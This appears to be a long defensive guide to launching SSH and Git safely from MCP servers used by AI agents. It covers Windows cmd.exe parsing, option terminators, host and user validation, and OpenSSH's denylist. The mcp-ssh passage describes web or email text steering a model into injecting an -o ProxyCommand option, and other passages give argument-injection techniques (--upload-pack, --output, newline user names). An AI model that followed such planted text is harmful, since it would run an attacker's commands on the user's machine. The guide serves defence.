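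- Python still starts the batch file and lets `cmd.exe` parse the arguments. In a proposal to document this, zooba (2024), a Python developer, argued that Windows behaves this way intentionally and that an application is already exploitable if an attacker can influence both the program and its arguments.

That reasoning does not apply to a tool that always runs the same batch file with an argument from the model. In that case the attacker does not choose the program, but Python still gives no protection.

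The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (2024) describes a way around Rust's first fix. Windows ignores spaces and full stops at the end of a file name, so Rust's check missed batch files with either one after the extension. Node's first fix was also incomplete, according to Tenable's *CVE-2024-27980*.

Node's current behaviour is safe but easy to undo. A developer who moves a working tool from Linux to Windows may see `spawn` fail with `EINVAL` and turn on `shell` to clear the error. `cmd.exe` then parses every argument. It is better to start the executable that the batch file runs. Many `.cmd` files installed by npm, for example, only start Node with a particular script, and the tool can do the same directly. If no such executable exists, the batch file should receive only fixed arguments written by the tool's author.

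`remote_check` avoids the problem because the SSH client on Windows is `ssh.exe`, an ordinary program. According to GitLab, a similar server, mcp-ssh, turned on the shell only so that Windows could find `ssh.exe` by name, which exposed its arguments to `cmd.exe`. Using the full path to `ssh.exe` would have made the shell unnecessary.

### Fixing the rest of the launch

The argument vector is only part of what a new program receives from the program that starts it. By default it also inherits the environment variables, the working directory and, depending on the language, the input stream. The author of `remote_check` can set all of them in one function:

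```python
import subprocess

SSH = "/usr/bin/ssh"
ENV = {"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin", "LC_ALL": "C"}

def launch(host, remote_command):
    return subprocess.run(
        [SSH, host, remote_command],
        env=ENV,
        cwd="/",
        stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL,
        capture_output=True,
        encoding="utf-8",
        errors="replace",
        timeout=20,
    )
```

The host comes from the checked list, and the tool's author wrote the text in `remote_command`. This function does not yet set any SSH options or protect the remote command.

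**Program path.** If a tool starts `ssh` without a full path, the search path determines which `ssh` runs, and the search varies between systems. When a Python tool supplies its own environment, that environment's `PATH` affects the search on Unix but not on Windows. When a Node tool supplies an environment without a `PATH`, Node searches `/usr/bin` and `/bin` on Unix, but on Windows it uses the `PATH` of the tool's own process. Python's documentation recommends a full path, which avoids these differences. Only an administrator should be able to change the directory that contains `ssh`.

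**Environment.** Both languages pass the tool's whole environment to the new program unless the author supplies another. That environment often contains API keys that `ssh` does not need, and some variables change how a program runs. On Linux, for example, `LD_PRELOAD` makes most programs load an extra library before they start. An allowlist of the few variables `ssh` needs is safer than a denylist of known bad ones. The example keeps a short `PATH` because `ssh` may start helper programs by name. If `ssh-agent` holds the key, the author also has to add `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, which contains the path to the `ssh-agent` socket.

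**Working directory.** An agent usually works in a project directory whose files it can change. A program that looks for settings or other files in its current directory could load something the agent wrote there. Starting the program in `/` prevents this. If the chosen directory does not exist, Node reports `ENOENT`, the same error as for a missing program, which can lead someone to check the program's path instead of the directory.

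A local MCP server usually receives requests through standard input. A program started from Python inherits that input by default, and `ssh` reads it to pass on to the remote command. Without `stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL`, `ssh` could consume the client's next request, and the agent would never get an answer. The server also sends protocol messages through standard output, so the tool has to capture what `ssh` prints instead of letting it write there. Even with `DEVNULL`, `ssh` can prompt for a password through the terminal.

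**Time limit.** A server that accepts a connection and then stops responding could keep the tool waiting indefinitely. With a 20-second limit, Python kills `ssh` when the time runs out and raises `TimeoutExpired`, which the tool can report to the model as an error. Node has no time limit by default. If the author sets one, Node sends `SIGTERM` when it expires. A program can ignore that signal, so `SIGKILL` is safer. Killing the local `ssh` may not stop the command on the server.

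The equivalent call in Node uses `spawn`, whose `stdio` option controls the input:

```js
const child = spawn("/usr/bin/ssh", [host, remoteCommand], {
  env: { PATH: "/usr/bin:/bin", LC_ALL: "C" },
  cwd: "/",
  stdio: ["ignore", "pipe", "pipe"],
  timeout: 20_000,
  killSignal: "SIGKILL",
});
```

Neither example limits how much output the program may return. Node's `exec` and `execFile` stop a program that prints more than 1 MiB, but `spawn` and Python's `run` have no such limit. The 500-line limit on logs helps only if the lines are short, so the author should also set a limit in bytes and stop `ssh` when its output exceeds that limit.

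### Who chooses the program

All of these measures assume that the tool's author chose the program. Another program has to start `remote_check` itself, however, and a settings file usually tells it how. MCP calls this arrangement STDIO, after the standard input and output streams that carry the messages. The agent application reads a command and its arguments from the settings, starts that command on the user's machine, and exchanges messages with it. An entry for `remote_check` could look like this:

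```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "remote_check": {
      "command": "/opt/remote_check/venv/bin/python",
      "args": ["/opt/remote_check/server.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

Anyone who can change the `command` field can run any program as the user. In 2026 this led to a dispute between OX Security, a security firm, and Anthropic, which created MCP. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists critical flaws in several products that let outsiders reach such settings. One of these products is GPT Researcher, a research agent with a web interface. An attacker could open the interface without logging in and enter an MCP configuration containing a command, which the server then ran. Visiting a malicious web page could also trigger the flaw on a user's own machine. OX blames the design of MCP, whose official software kits start any command they receive.

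According to DevOps Daily's *The MCP Design Flaw That Exposes 150M Downloads to RCE*, a second-hand account, Anthropic disagrees and considers the behaviour to be "by design" and sanitization to be "the developer's responsibility". The article also reports up to 200,000 vulnerable instances and lists ten CVEs, including one in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway to language models.

Anthropic has a point about the mechanism, because a setting that starts a local server has to name a program, and starting that program is what the user asked for. An attacker who controls the `command` field does not need a shell or special characters, although the article describes the problem as shell injection. Sanitization would not help much, because the path of a dangerous program looks just like the path of a safe one.

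OX is more persuasive about the consequences. When ten products contain a similar mistake, telling each developer to be careful is probably not enough. The software kits could reject commands that the operator has not approved, or at least make it harder to connect the field to a web form. GPT Researcher would still have been at fault for accepting the setting from someone who had not logged in.

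An operator can act before the two companies agree. Only the operator should name the program, and the settings entry that names it should be in a file that neither the model nor a visitor to a web page can change. `server.py` needs the same protection because it runs outside the sandbox.

Ordinary file permissions do not fully enforce this. Version 2 of ssh-mcp will not start if another account can change its configuration, but an agent usually runs under the same account as its user. For `remote_check`, the operator can keep the script and settings outside every directory that sandboxed commands may write to, and deny the agent's built-in editing tools access to them. Making an administrator the owner of `/opt/remote_check` is safer still, because the agent's account can then run the tool but not change it.

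## Stopping values from being read as options

The `launch` function keeps the local shell from interpreting the host value, but it does not prevent argument injection, because `ssh` would still read a host of `-V` as an option. An argument vector does not record who wrote each string, so `ssh` treats an option from the model exactly like one from the tool's author.

### What an injected option can do

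Most options are as harmless as `-V`, but some exist to run another program or write a file. *end of options* (2026), a blog post about Git's argument parsing, gives several examples. The `-o` option of `ssh` accepts settings that start local programs, such as `ProxyCommand`. The `--upload-pack` option of `git clone` names the program that serves the repository at the other end. Mercurial, another version control system, has an option that can redefine one of its subcommands as a shell command. The `--output` option turns `git diff`, an otherwise harmless command, into one that writes files.

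All of these options work as documented, so the fault is in the program that passed the value. `docker build` had this flaw in 2019 (CVE-2019-13139). It ran `git` directly with an argument list, as guides to avoiding shell injection recommend, but part of a repository URL could reach `git fetch` as an option. GCVE's *CWE-88* page lists 758 vulnerabilities of this type.

### The mcp-ssh advisory

The MCP server mcp-ssh, from AiondaDotCom, lets an agent use the hosts in a user's SSH configuration. According to its README in Glama's *MCP SSH Agent*, six of its seven tools take a `hostAlias` parameter. One of the six runs any command on the host, and another, `checkConnectivity`, only tests whether it accepts a connection.

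Before version 1.3.5, the server passed `hostAlias` to `ssh` and to `scp`, which copies files over SSH, without preventing either program from reading it as an option. OSV's *GHSA-p4h8-56qp-hpgv* (2026) describes how text on a web page or in an email could steer the model into supplying an `-o` option with a `ProxyCommand` setting instead of a host name. `ssh` runs that command to make its connection, so the command ran on the user's own machine before `ssh` contacted any server. The attacker didn't need an account anywhere. The command could read whatever the MCP server's process could read, including SSH keys, browser cookies and the credentials of other MCP servers.

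The advisory scores the flaw 8.7 out of 10, which probably overstates what an attacker gained if the user had approved every tool. The README warns that the server's file-transfer tools can already read and write any local file that the process can, and that its command tool can run anything on a configured host. The flaw mattered more to a user who had approved only `checkConnectivity`, because a connection test could run a program on their machine.

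On Windows, the server had a second problem because it started `ssh.exe` through a shell. `cmd.exe` parsed the host alias, the remote command and the two file paths, and an ampersand in any of them could start another local command. An option terminator could not have stopped this shell injection, because `cmd.exe` parses the line before `ssh` starts.

Version 1.3.5, released on 11 April 2026, contains four repairs:

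| Repair | What it stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| `--` in every `ssh` and `scp` call | `ssh` reading the alias as an option | a connection to any machine |
| A strict pattern for `hostAlias` | a leading hyphen, and characters that are special to a shell | any host name that fits the pattern |
| A check that the user's SSH files contain the alias | connections to machines the user has not set up or visited | the wrong choice among known machines |
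| Full paths to `ssh.exe` and `scp.exe`, with no shell | `cmd.exe` parsing any of the four parameters | an alias that `ssh` reads as an option |

Any one of the first three would have blocked the injected `ProxyCommand`. The fourth deals only with the Windows flaw.

AiondaDotCom's *Releases* gives the pattern as `^[A-Za-z0-9_.@:][A-Za-z0-9._@:-]*$`. The first pair of brackets lists the characters that may begin an alias and omits the hyphen, so `-V` fails. The second pair allows hyphens after the first character, so `web-1` passes.

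The known-host check is looser than the table of aliases in `remote_check` because it accepts names from `known_hosts`, where `ssh` stores the keys of servers it has connected to. That file may still list a server the user logged in to once, years ago.

The package had already needed one security fix. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9654* (2025), published that August, describes a command injection flaw in versions up to 1.0.3 and recommends version 1.1.0. Users who upgraded still had the unguarded host alias for another seven months.

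### How the terminator works in `ssh`

An option terminator is the argument `--`, after which many programs treat every string as data. `rm -- -f`, for example, removes a file called `-f`. `ssh` needs more care than `rm`, because it accepts options on both sides of the host name. In version 10.2 of OpenSSH, as Debian's *ssh.c* shows, it handles its arguments like this:

1. It reads options from the left until it reaches `--` or a string that isn't an option.
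2. It takes the next string as the destination.
3. If more strings follow and there was no `--`, it starts reading options again after the destination.
4. It joins whatever remains into the remote command.

With `ssh web1 df -h`, `ssh` stops its second round of reading options at `df`, so `-h` goes to the server as part of the command. If the command is `ssh web1 -V`, `ssh` finds `-V` in the second round and prints the local version number. The mcp-ssh advisory therefore slightly overstates the problem in saying that `ssh` reads such strings as options "regardless of position", but a tool that fixes the host and lets the model write the start of the remote command is still exposed.

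The position of `--` matters. These are the results for the harmless value `-V`:

| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `ssh web1 -V` | `ssh` prints its version and doesn't connect |
| `ssh -- web1 -V` | `ssh` connects and sends `-V` as the remote command |
| `ssh web1 -- -V` | the same |
| `ssh -V -- uptime` | `ssh` prints its version, because `--` comes too late |
| `ssh -- -V uptime` | `ssh` rejects `-V` as a host name |

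The terminator has to come before the first string that could contain a value from the model. In the third command, it protects the remote command but would not protect the host.

The last result comes from a separate check in OpenSSH 10.2, which refuses any host name that begins with a hyphen. `ssh` makes this check only after identifying the host. Without `--`, it reads `-V` as an option, so the check never runs. The check does help with a value such as `root@-V`, which mcp-ssh's pattern accepts, because `ssh` splits the string at the `@` and then rejects the second half.

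OpenSSH clients from before August 2017 give less protection. They read options both before and after the host name, and putting `--` before the host ends only the first round, so `ssh -- web1 -V` still prints the version. In 2004 a user complained on the OpenSSH mailing list about options after the host name. Lindstrom (2004), in *openssh continues to process dash arguements after hostname*, replied that accepting them supported the command-line style of `rsh`, an older remote login program, and another reply mentioned hundreds of scripts that might depend on the behaviour. djm (2017), in *upstream commit*, made `--` end both rounds, because after more than twenty years it was too late to remove options after the host name.

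For `remote_check`, the repair is one extra string in the argument list:

```python
[SSH, "--", host, remote_command]
```

Any SSH options that the author adds later belong between `SSH` and `"--"`. If they came after `"--"`, `ssh` would treat the first one as the host.

The terminator applies only to the local `ssh`. On the server, `df` parses its own arguments and never receives the `--` that came before `web1`. If a future check puts a path from the model into the remote command, that command will need its own terminator, and the path will need to be protected from interpretation by the remote shell.

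### Programs that ignore the terminator

The operating system doesn't interpret `--`, so it works only in programs that support it. In a group of flaws disclosed in August 2017, Git, Mercurial and Subversion passed host names from repository URLs to `ssh`, which could read them as options. Subversion added `--` to its default `ssh` command. Git and Mercurial checked the host name instead, partly because some SSH clients don't support `--`.

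The developers of Phabricator, a set of web tools for hosting and reviewing code, checked their own exposure at the time. In the Phabricator discussion *Git, Mercurial and Subversion could all execute arbitrary commands*, one participant gave PuTTY's `ssh` as an example of a client that does not support `--`. Another pointed out that `git ls-remote` had not accepted `--` until January 2016.

Phabricator's test is worth copying. A developer used `-oxyz` as the host name, which is harmless because SSH has no setting called `xyz`. Without the terminator, `ssh` reported "Bad configuration option: xyz", so it had parsed the value as an option. With the terminator, it reported that it could not find a host called `-oxyz`. OpenSSH 10.2 would report invalid characters in the host name instead. In any program, an error about an unknown option shows that the program parsed the value as an option.

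If a program has no option terminator, the tool can often start the argument with fixed text instead. Some programs accept a value as part of a named option, such as `--name=VALUE`, and the option parser then doesn't treat a hyphen at the start of `VALUE` as the start of a new option. For files, the tool can pass a full path, which begins with a slash. These forms prevent the value from being read as a separate option, but the tool still has to check which name or file it refers to.

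### Git revisions need a different marker

A revision in Git is a name for a state of the project, such as a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Many Git commands accept both revisions and file paths, so `foo` in `git log foo` could be a branch or a file. Git uses `--` to separate the two. In `git log main -- README.md`, `main` is a revision and `README.md` is a path.

This leaves `--` unable to protect a revision. If the tool puts it in front, Git looks for a file with that name. If the tool puts it behind, Git knows that the value isn't a path but can still read it as an option. Git 2.24.0, released in November 2019, added a separate marker called `--end-of-options`:

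| Command | How Git reads `VALUE` |
|---|---|
| `git log VALUE --` | as an option if it starts with a hyphen, otherwise as a revision |
| `git log -- VALUE` | as a path |
| `git log --end-of-options VALUE --` | as a revision |

According to the Git commit message that introduced `--end-of-options`, passing `--` as a revision after this marker may still make the command fail, but it will not trigger an unexpected option. Git's manual describes the marker as another name for `--` in commands that don't distinguish revisions from paths.

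King (2019), who wrote that part of the manual, expected the marker to work "effectively everywhere". According to *end of options*, `git rev-parse` did not support it until version 2.30.0. `git reset` and `git checkout` failed when given the marker before version 2.43.1, released in early 2024. Ubuntu 20.04 comes with Git 2.25.1, which accepts the marker in `git fetch` but not in `git rev-parse`. A tool's author therefore has to know which subcommand the tool runs and the oldest version of Git it may use.

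These version limits have discouraged people from using `--end-of-options`. In the post's July 2026 check of nineteen package managers, seventeen started the `git` program, and only Go's used the marker. The maintainers of Composer, the PHP package manager, called the marker the right fix for one of Composer's flaws, but they rejected branch names with a leading hyphen instead because they still had to support older versions of Git.

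#### A log command that writes files

git-mcp-server gives agents tools for working with Git repositories. Three of them, `git_log`, `git_diff` and `git_show`, accept a revision from the model. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* reports that the server did not check it for a leading hyphen. An attacker could supply the `--output` option and make Git write a file outside the repository, anywhere that the process had permission to write. The flaw is CVE-2026-85626, published in September 2026, and VulnCheck lists versions up to 2.15.3 as affected.

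Letting an agent run these three commands without approval would have been a mistake here because of what a single parameter could contain. An operator could reasonably have made that mistake, since the commands normally only display information.

Like mcp-ssh, the project had already fixed a different kind of injection. Versions before 2.1.5 put parameters into a command string and passed it to `exec`, according to *CVE-2025-53107* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

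Another project with a similar name, mcp-server-git, had the same weakness in its diff and checkout functions. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68144*, its developers rejected values that start with a hyphen and then used `rev_parse` to check that the value referred to a real revision. It makes sense to check for the hyphen first because `git rev-parse` also parses options, so passing it an unchecked value could repeat the original mistake.

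The `git_log` tool could reject values that start with a hyphen and also pass `--end-of-options` to Git. If the agent only needs to compare a few branches, the tool can offer their names as a fixed list and reject everything else.

#### A commit hash that was not a hash

pnpm installs JavaScript packages and records the exact version of each one in a lockfile. If a package comes from a Git repository, the lockfile contains its commit hash, which should be 40 hexadecimal characters. Until June 2026, pnpm accepted any string. In the path it used for shallow downloads, which fetch only the latest state of a repository, it put that string at the end of two commands:

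```
git fetch --depth 1 origin COMMIT
git checkout COMMIT
```

An attacker who could edit the lockfile, perhaps through a pull request, could replace the hash with an `--upload-pack` option and run a program on the machine of anyone who installed the project. GCVE rates this vulnerability, CVE-2026-50014, as moderate because it worked only when pnpm fetched the package over SSH or from a local repository. Git ignores the option over HTTPS, the usual transport.

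The report suggested two repairs: put `--` before the revision, and accept only 40 hexadecimal characters. The suggestion about `--` is correct for one command and wrong for the other:

```
git fetch --depth 1 origin -- COMMIT
git checkout -- COMMIT
```

`git fetch` takes no file paths, so `--` ends the options and Git fetches the commit as before. In `git checkout`, `--` makes Git treat the commit hash as a file name. No such file would normally exist, so legitimate installations would fail. Moving `--` to the end, as in `git checkout COMMIT --`, would make them work again but would also let Git read the value as an option. `--end-of-options` would solve both problems, but only for users with Git 2.43.1 or later.

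The format check works with every version of Git, because a hexadecimal string can't start with a hyphen. Kochan's *pnpm 11.4* describes this check as the fix, which pnpm now runs before starting Git, refusing any value that fails. A tool that copies the rule would reject the 64-character hashes that some newer repositories use.

Some projects avoid the problem by using a Git library instead of starting the `git` program. The library doesn't parse a command line, so an attacker has no argument list in which to insert an option. However, when Git fixes a security flaw in how it writes files, the library's developers must make the same fix, and users depend on them to do so promptly. One such library, go-git, still had an argument injection flaw in the only feature that started the `git` program.

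### Which defence to choose first

A closed set, such as the hosts and services in `remote_check`, is best wherever the job allows it. The author can check once, when the tool starts, that no listed value begins with a hyphen.

If there are too many values to list, the next choice is to require a strict format. Commit hashes suit this well because their format excludes hyphens. The pattern has to match the whole string. In Python, `re.fullmatch` does that, while a pattern ending in `$` also accepts a trailing newline.

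Branch names and file names vary too much to fit a narrow format, but the tool can at least refuse those that start with a hyphen. This rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on the version of the program. It can reject a legitimate value, such as a file named `-f`, but few users will notice.

The terminator comes last because its effect depends on the program, the subcommand and sometimes the version. It also doesn't limit which host or file the model chooses. But it adds only one string, and it should be in every call to a program that supports it.

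Using both a check on the value and a terminator in the call is better than using either alone, because they tend to fail for different reasons. If someone loosens the check's pattern by mistake, or a new parameter reaches the program unchecked, the terminator can still stop the value from being read as an option. The check still helps if the user's `ssh` is PuTTY's, where the terminator has no effect.

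In 2017, Phabricator needed both host name validation and the `--` separator. Its pattern for host names allowed a leading hyphen, so `-oxyz` passed. The script that started `ssh` put `--` before the host, so `ssh` treated the value as a name. The developer then found a way around both defences. A Mercurial repository could contain the address of a second repository, and Phabricator did not check that address or always use its script to connect to it. He released a fix the same week. A few months later, Ubuntu's *CVE-2017-17536* (2017) recorded that Phabricator had also failed to block dangerous options to Mercurial itself.

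Go's developers also added `--` before repository addresses in 2019, then had to return to the problem in January 2026, when they added `--end-of-options` across their Git calls after a report of another flaw. They admitted in the commit message that the code still made it too easy to reintroduce such mistakes.

One way to reduce that risk is to put the check and the terminator in the same function, and to let no other code build the command. For a tool that shows a commit, the function could look like this:

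```python
import re

GIT = "/usr/bin/git"

def show_args(commit):
    if type(commit) is not str or not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9a-f]{40}", commit):
        raise ValueError("commit must be 40 hexadecimal characters")
    return [GIT, "show", "--end-of-options", commit, "--"]
```

If someone later changes the pattern to accept branch names, `--end-of-options` will already be there. The greater danger is a second function that calls `git show` directly. GitPython, a Python library that runs `git`, guarded against dangerous options in one function but not in a closely related one.

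## Validating host names, user names and ports

`remote_check` accepts three host names, which a reviewer can read in a few seconds. Many SSH tools let the model supply any host, and some also take a user name and a port. These tools need format rules for each value. Even a correctly formatted value can be unsafe, because `ssh` may insert it into a shell command, or a valid name may lead to a machine the operator never meant to expose.

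### Stored destinations and free-form hosts

The lookup from host alias to machine can be a short table in the tool's code:

```python
from typing import NamedTuple

class Destination(NamedTuple):
    address: str
    port: int
    user: str

DESTINATIONS = {
    "web1": Destination("192.0.2.11", 22, "monitor"),
    "web2": Destination("192.0.2.12", 22, "monitor"),
    "web3": Destination("192.0.2.13", 2222, "monitor"),
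}

def destination_args(alias):
    d = DESTINATIONS[alias]
    return ["-p", str(d.port), "-l", d.user, "--", d.address]
```

The alias only selects a row, so `ssh` never receives a string that the model wrote. A complete row would also specify the key. In JavaScript, the table should be a `Map`, because looking up `constructor` in a plain object would find an inherited property.

A lookup table suits named servers that stay in place for months, but nobody could keep one current by hand for test machines that a build system creates and deletes within an hour. For those, the tool can often fetch the list of machines from the cloud provider at the time of the call, which still gives it a closed set. Alternatively, the model can supply one label, such as `build-417`, and the tool can add a fixed ending, such as `.test.example.com`, so that the model can reach only names in a domain the operator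 controls.

A tool should accept a free-form host only as a last resort, when its users need to reach machines that no list contains. An attacker who steers the model could then choose the server, which would receive the user name and the public keys that `ssh` offers. If the login succeeded, the model would receive whatever the server sent back. mcp-ssh reduces this risk without a separate table by requiring that the user's SSH files already contain the host.

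### The form of a host name

A host name consists of labels separated by dots. Each label has 1 to 63 letters, digits or hyphens, and it can't begin or end with a hyphen. The whole name can have up to 253 characters, because the domain name system (DNS) stores a name in at most 255 bytes. The DNS puts a length byte before each label and a zero byte at the end, so a name of *n* characters needs *n* + 2 bytes.

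The rules for labels accept some values that aren't names, such as `127.1` and `2130706433`. Many systems still support old ways of writing an IPv4 address and treat both as `127.0.0.1`, the local machine. The tool can exclude such values by requiring the last label to begin with a letter, as every public top-level domain does.

It is also sensible to require at least one dot. Some systems add a domain to a short name such as `web1`, so the same value could lead to different machines on different networks. A free-form check could look like this:

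```python
import ipaddress
import re

LABEL = r"[a-z0-9](?:[a-z0-9-]{0,61}[a-z0-9])?"
LAST = r"[a-z](?:[a-z0-9-]{0,61}[a-z0-9])?"
NAME = re.compile(rf"(?:{LABEL}\.)+{LAST}")

def check_host(value):
    if type(value) is not str or len(value) > 253:
        raise ValueError("host must be a string of at most 253 characters")
    if NAME.fullmatch(value):
        return value
    if "%" in value:
        raise ValueError("host must not contain %")
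    ipaddress.ip_address(value)  # raises ValueError if invalid
    return value
```

The pattern accepts only lower-case letters and no trailing dot, so each name has a single spelling. It will reject the names of some real machines. Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, points out that underscores are common in host names although the standard forbids them (Miller (2026), in *Re: Announce: OpenSSH 10.3 released*). Operators with such machines can add the underscore to the pattern, since it has no special meaning to a shell.

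The tool should accept host names with non-ASCII characters only in the ASCII form that DNS stores, such as `xn--bcher-kva.example` for `bücher.example`. A Cyrillic letter can look exactly like a Latin one, so a person approving the call might not notice that the host is a different machine. Some libraries also convert characters before the lookup. For example, Python's socket functions turn full-width letters into ordinary ones and treat the ideographic full stop as a dot, so a check that ran before the conversion would have examined a different name.

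Shorthand and flags in regular expressions can allow non-ASCII characters. In Python, `\w` matches letters from any alphabet, `\d` matches digits from any script, and `[a-z]` with the `IGNORECASE` flag also matches four non-ASCII letters.

### Addresses, ports and combined forms

An IPv4 address should have four decimal numbers from 0 to 255 with no leading zeros, because some programs read `010` as eight. Current versions of Python's `ipaddress` module enforce this.

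In an IPv6 address such as `fe80::1%eth0`, the text after the percent sign names a network interface. The same module accepts almost any text there, including a semicolon, so `check_host` rejects any host containing a percent sign before calling the module.

Brackets separate an IPv6 address from a port, as in `[2001:db8::10]:22`. If the port has its own parameter, the tool can reject brackets. A tool that must accept the combined form should check the address and port separately, then pass `ssh` the address without brackets.

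A port is an integer from 1 to 65535. The tool should require a JSON number, because converting text can accept unexpected forms. Python's `int`, for example, converts `" 22 "`, `"2_2"` and `"٢٢"` (Arabic-Indic digits) to 22. Most tools need only one or two ports and can allow only those.

`ssh` also accepts destinations that combine several values, and a tool should reject all of these in its host parameter. For example, `root@web1.example.com` supplies a user as well as a host. `ssh` splits such a string at the last `@`, according to the source code in *jcs's openbsd hax*, a developer's copy of OpenBSD's repository. A tool that split it at the first `@` could approve one host while `ssh` connected to another. An address that begins with `ssh://` can set the user, host and port at once, and `ssh` decodes percent-encoded characters in the user name, so a filter that checks the text before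 decoding can miss them.

The options in `destination_args` give some protection if a combined form gets through, because `ssh` ignores the user and port in the destination when the command line already contains `-l` and `-p`. Refusing the value is still better, because otherwise the tool's log would show `root@web1.example.com` for a login that used the `monitor` account.

### User names

The choice of user is mainly a question of permissions. `root` is a valid name, so matching it against a pattern can't determine whether the model should be allowed to use it. The operator should store the user with the host, or offer a short list of permitted users.

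If neither is possible, a reasonable pattern is a lower-case letter or underscore followed by up to 31 letters, digits, underscores or hyphens. Miller warns that real user names fairly often contain `%`, `@`, `\` and `/`. Many Windows accounts, for instance, use a backslash to separate the domain from the user. OpenSSH has to support such names because it serves everyone. The SSH standard allows any Unicode text, and Leadbeater (2025) explains in *Re: Announce: OpenSSH 10.1 released* that this makes it hard for OpenSSH to introduce an ASCII-only rule. A developer writing a tool for a few servers can check which accounts exist.

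### Matching the whole string

Most patterns for names begin with `^` and end with `$`, which many developers understand as the start and end of the string. In Python and several other languages, `$` also matches just before a final line break.

| Language | What `$` matches by default | How to require the real end |
|---|---|---|
| Python | the end, or just before a final line break | `re.fullmatch`, or `\Z` |
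| Perl, PHP, Java and .NET | the end, or just before a final line break | `\z` |
| Ruby | the end of any line | `\z`, with `\A` for the start |
| JavaScript and Go | only the end | `$`, without multiline mode |

Ruby's rule is the most dangerous because a value can pass if just one of its lines is valid. Uppercase `\Z` rejects a final line break in Python but allows one in the other languages that support it.

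The pattern that mcp-ssh adopted for host aliases ends in `$`, which is correct in JavaScript. Developers often copy patterns from one language to another, and in Python this one would accept an alias that ends in a line break if used with `re.match`.

A related mistake is to validate a cleaned copy of the value and then use the original. If the code validates `value.strip()` but passes `value` to `ssh`, the argument still contains any spaces and line breaks that `strip` removed from the copy. The tool has to use the same string that it validated.

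### How a checked argument can still reach a shell

Suppose that a tool lets the model choose the user name, starts `ssh` with an argument vector, and puts `--` before the host. No shell has parsed the value so far, but the operator's SSH configuration contains these lines:

```
Host *.example.com
    ProxyCommand /usr/local/bin/connect %r@%h:%p
```

With the harmless user name `$HOME`, an OpenSSH client older than version 10.6 handles the call like this:

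1. `ssh` receives `$HOME` as the value of `-l`, as one string.
2. The host is `web1.example.com`, so the block applies and `ssh` takes its `ProxyCommand`.
3. `ssh` replaces the tokens, which produces `/usr/local/bin/connect $HOME@web1.example.com:22`.
4. `ssh` gives this line to the user's shell, which replaces `$HOME` with the path of the home directory.

The `connect` program receives a directory instead of a user name. If the model had named a variable holding an API key, the program would have received the key and might have sent it to a proxy or written it to a log. The short environment in `launch` limits what this could reveal, but other shell syntax could run a command.

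OpenBSD's *ssh_config* manual lists the tokens each setting accepts. `ProxyCommand` can use the remote host (`%h`), the host as the caller typed it (`%n`), the port (`%p`) and the remote user (`%r`). `Match exec` accepts all of these and several more. `LocalCommand`, which runs a local command after ssh connects if the user has enabled it, accepts every token.

`ProxyJump` reaches a server through an intermediate one. According to the code in *jcs's openbsd hax*, `ssh` turns this setting into a `ProxyCommand` by pasting the jump host and its user name into a command string. A jump host from the model therefore needs the same checks as the destination, even though `ProxyJump` takes a host instead of a command.

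The operator can switch off `ProxyCommand` for the tool, which removes the most common route for command injection. The tool should still check its values, because someone may later need a proxy and switch `ProxyCommand` back on.

### OpenSSH's growing denylist

OpenSSH now refuses many dangerous names itself. It does this with a denylist, which its developers have had to extend repeatedly:

| Version | Date | Change to names given on the command line |
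|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | December 2023 | refuses most shell metacharacters in host and user names |
| 10.0 | April 2025 | refuses commas in host names |
| 10.1 | October 2025 | refuses control characters in user names |
| 10.3 | April 2026 | checks user names earlier, and checks jump hosts |
| 10.6 | October 2026 | refuses `$` and `\` in user names |

The first change followed a report that a Git repository could contain a submodule (a link to a second repository) whose host or user name included shell characters. Git passed the name to `ssh`, and a `ProxyCommand` could then pass it to a shell. This flaw became CVE-2023-51385. In its notes for version 9.6, OpenSSH (2023) warned that it was "infeasible" for `ssh` to filter every character that might matter. Solar Designer (2023), in *CVE-2023-51385, CVE-2023-6004*, reported the same weakness in libssh, a separate library that other programs use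 for SSH connections.

In the 9.6 code, OpenBSD's developers refused more characters in host names than in user names. They refused `$`, `\`, whitespace and control characters in host names, but in user names they allowed `$` and control characters and refused a backslash only at the end. Two of the later fixes, in 10.1 and 10.6, extended to user names restrictions that had applied to host names since 2023.

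OpenSSH 10.0 banned commas in host names (OpenSSH, 2025). A comma has no special meaning in an ordinary command, but `known_hosts` uses it to separate names. Leadbeater found that if a user accepted the key of a host with a comma in its name, an attacker might be able to impersonate other hosts. The earlier denylist was written with shells in mind and did not include the comma. An allowlist of letters, digits, hyphens and dots would have excluded it, even if nobody knew how `known_hosts` was parsed.

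#### Line breaks in user names

David Leadbeater also reported the flaw behind the 10.1 change, CVE-2025-61984, and describes it in dgl.cx's *Bash a newline*. `ssh` puts `exec` in front of a `ProxyCommand`, so the shell replaces itself with the proxy program and should never reach a second line. But after certain errors in the first line, Bash, fish and csh run the next line anyway. The list of characters banned from user names did not include those needed to cause such an error, so a name with a line break could run a command. Zsh stopped at the error, so the same name was harmless there.

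An attack needed a `ProxyCommand` that used the remote user name. Teleport, a product for managing access to servers, generated such configurations. Leadbeater considered real attacks very unlikely. For people who couldn't upgrade, he recommended putting the token in single quotes, as `'%r'`; double quotes were not enough. `ssh` rejects user names that contain a single quote, so the value can't end the quotation.

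Leadbeater's example uses `%r`, while the release notes from OpenSSH (2025) describe a `ProxyCommand` with `%u`. The manual supports Leadbeater, since it defines `%u` as the local user name and `ProxyCommand` doesn't accept that token. The notes for version 10.3 also mention `%u`, but in `Match exec`, which does accept it. Even there, a caller who controls the remote user name controls `%r`, so anyone reviewing a configuration should search for `%r` as well as `%u`.

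#### A check that ran too late

In version 9.6, `ssh` checked the host and user name together before it read any configuration. Later code, which *jcs's openbsd hax* preserves, still checks the host at that point but checks the user name only after reading the configuration files. The developers probably moved the user name check so that it would also cover names that `ssh` builds from tokens in a `User` setting. But `Match exec` runs while `ssh` is reading the configuration files, so its command could receive a user name that `ssh` would later reject.

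OpenSSH (2026) corrected the order in version 10.3, which also began to check the user and host names in `-J`, the command-line form of `ProxyJump`. The stack.watch record *OpenSSH <=10.2* (2026) lists the late check as CVE-2026-35386, with a small impact, high attack complexity and a non-default configuration required for an attack.

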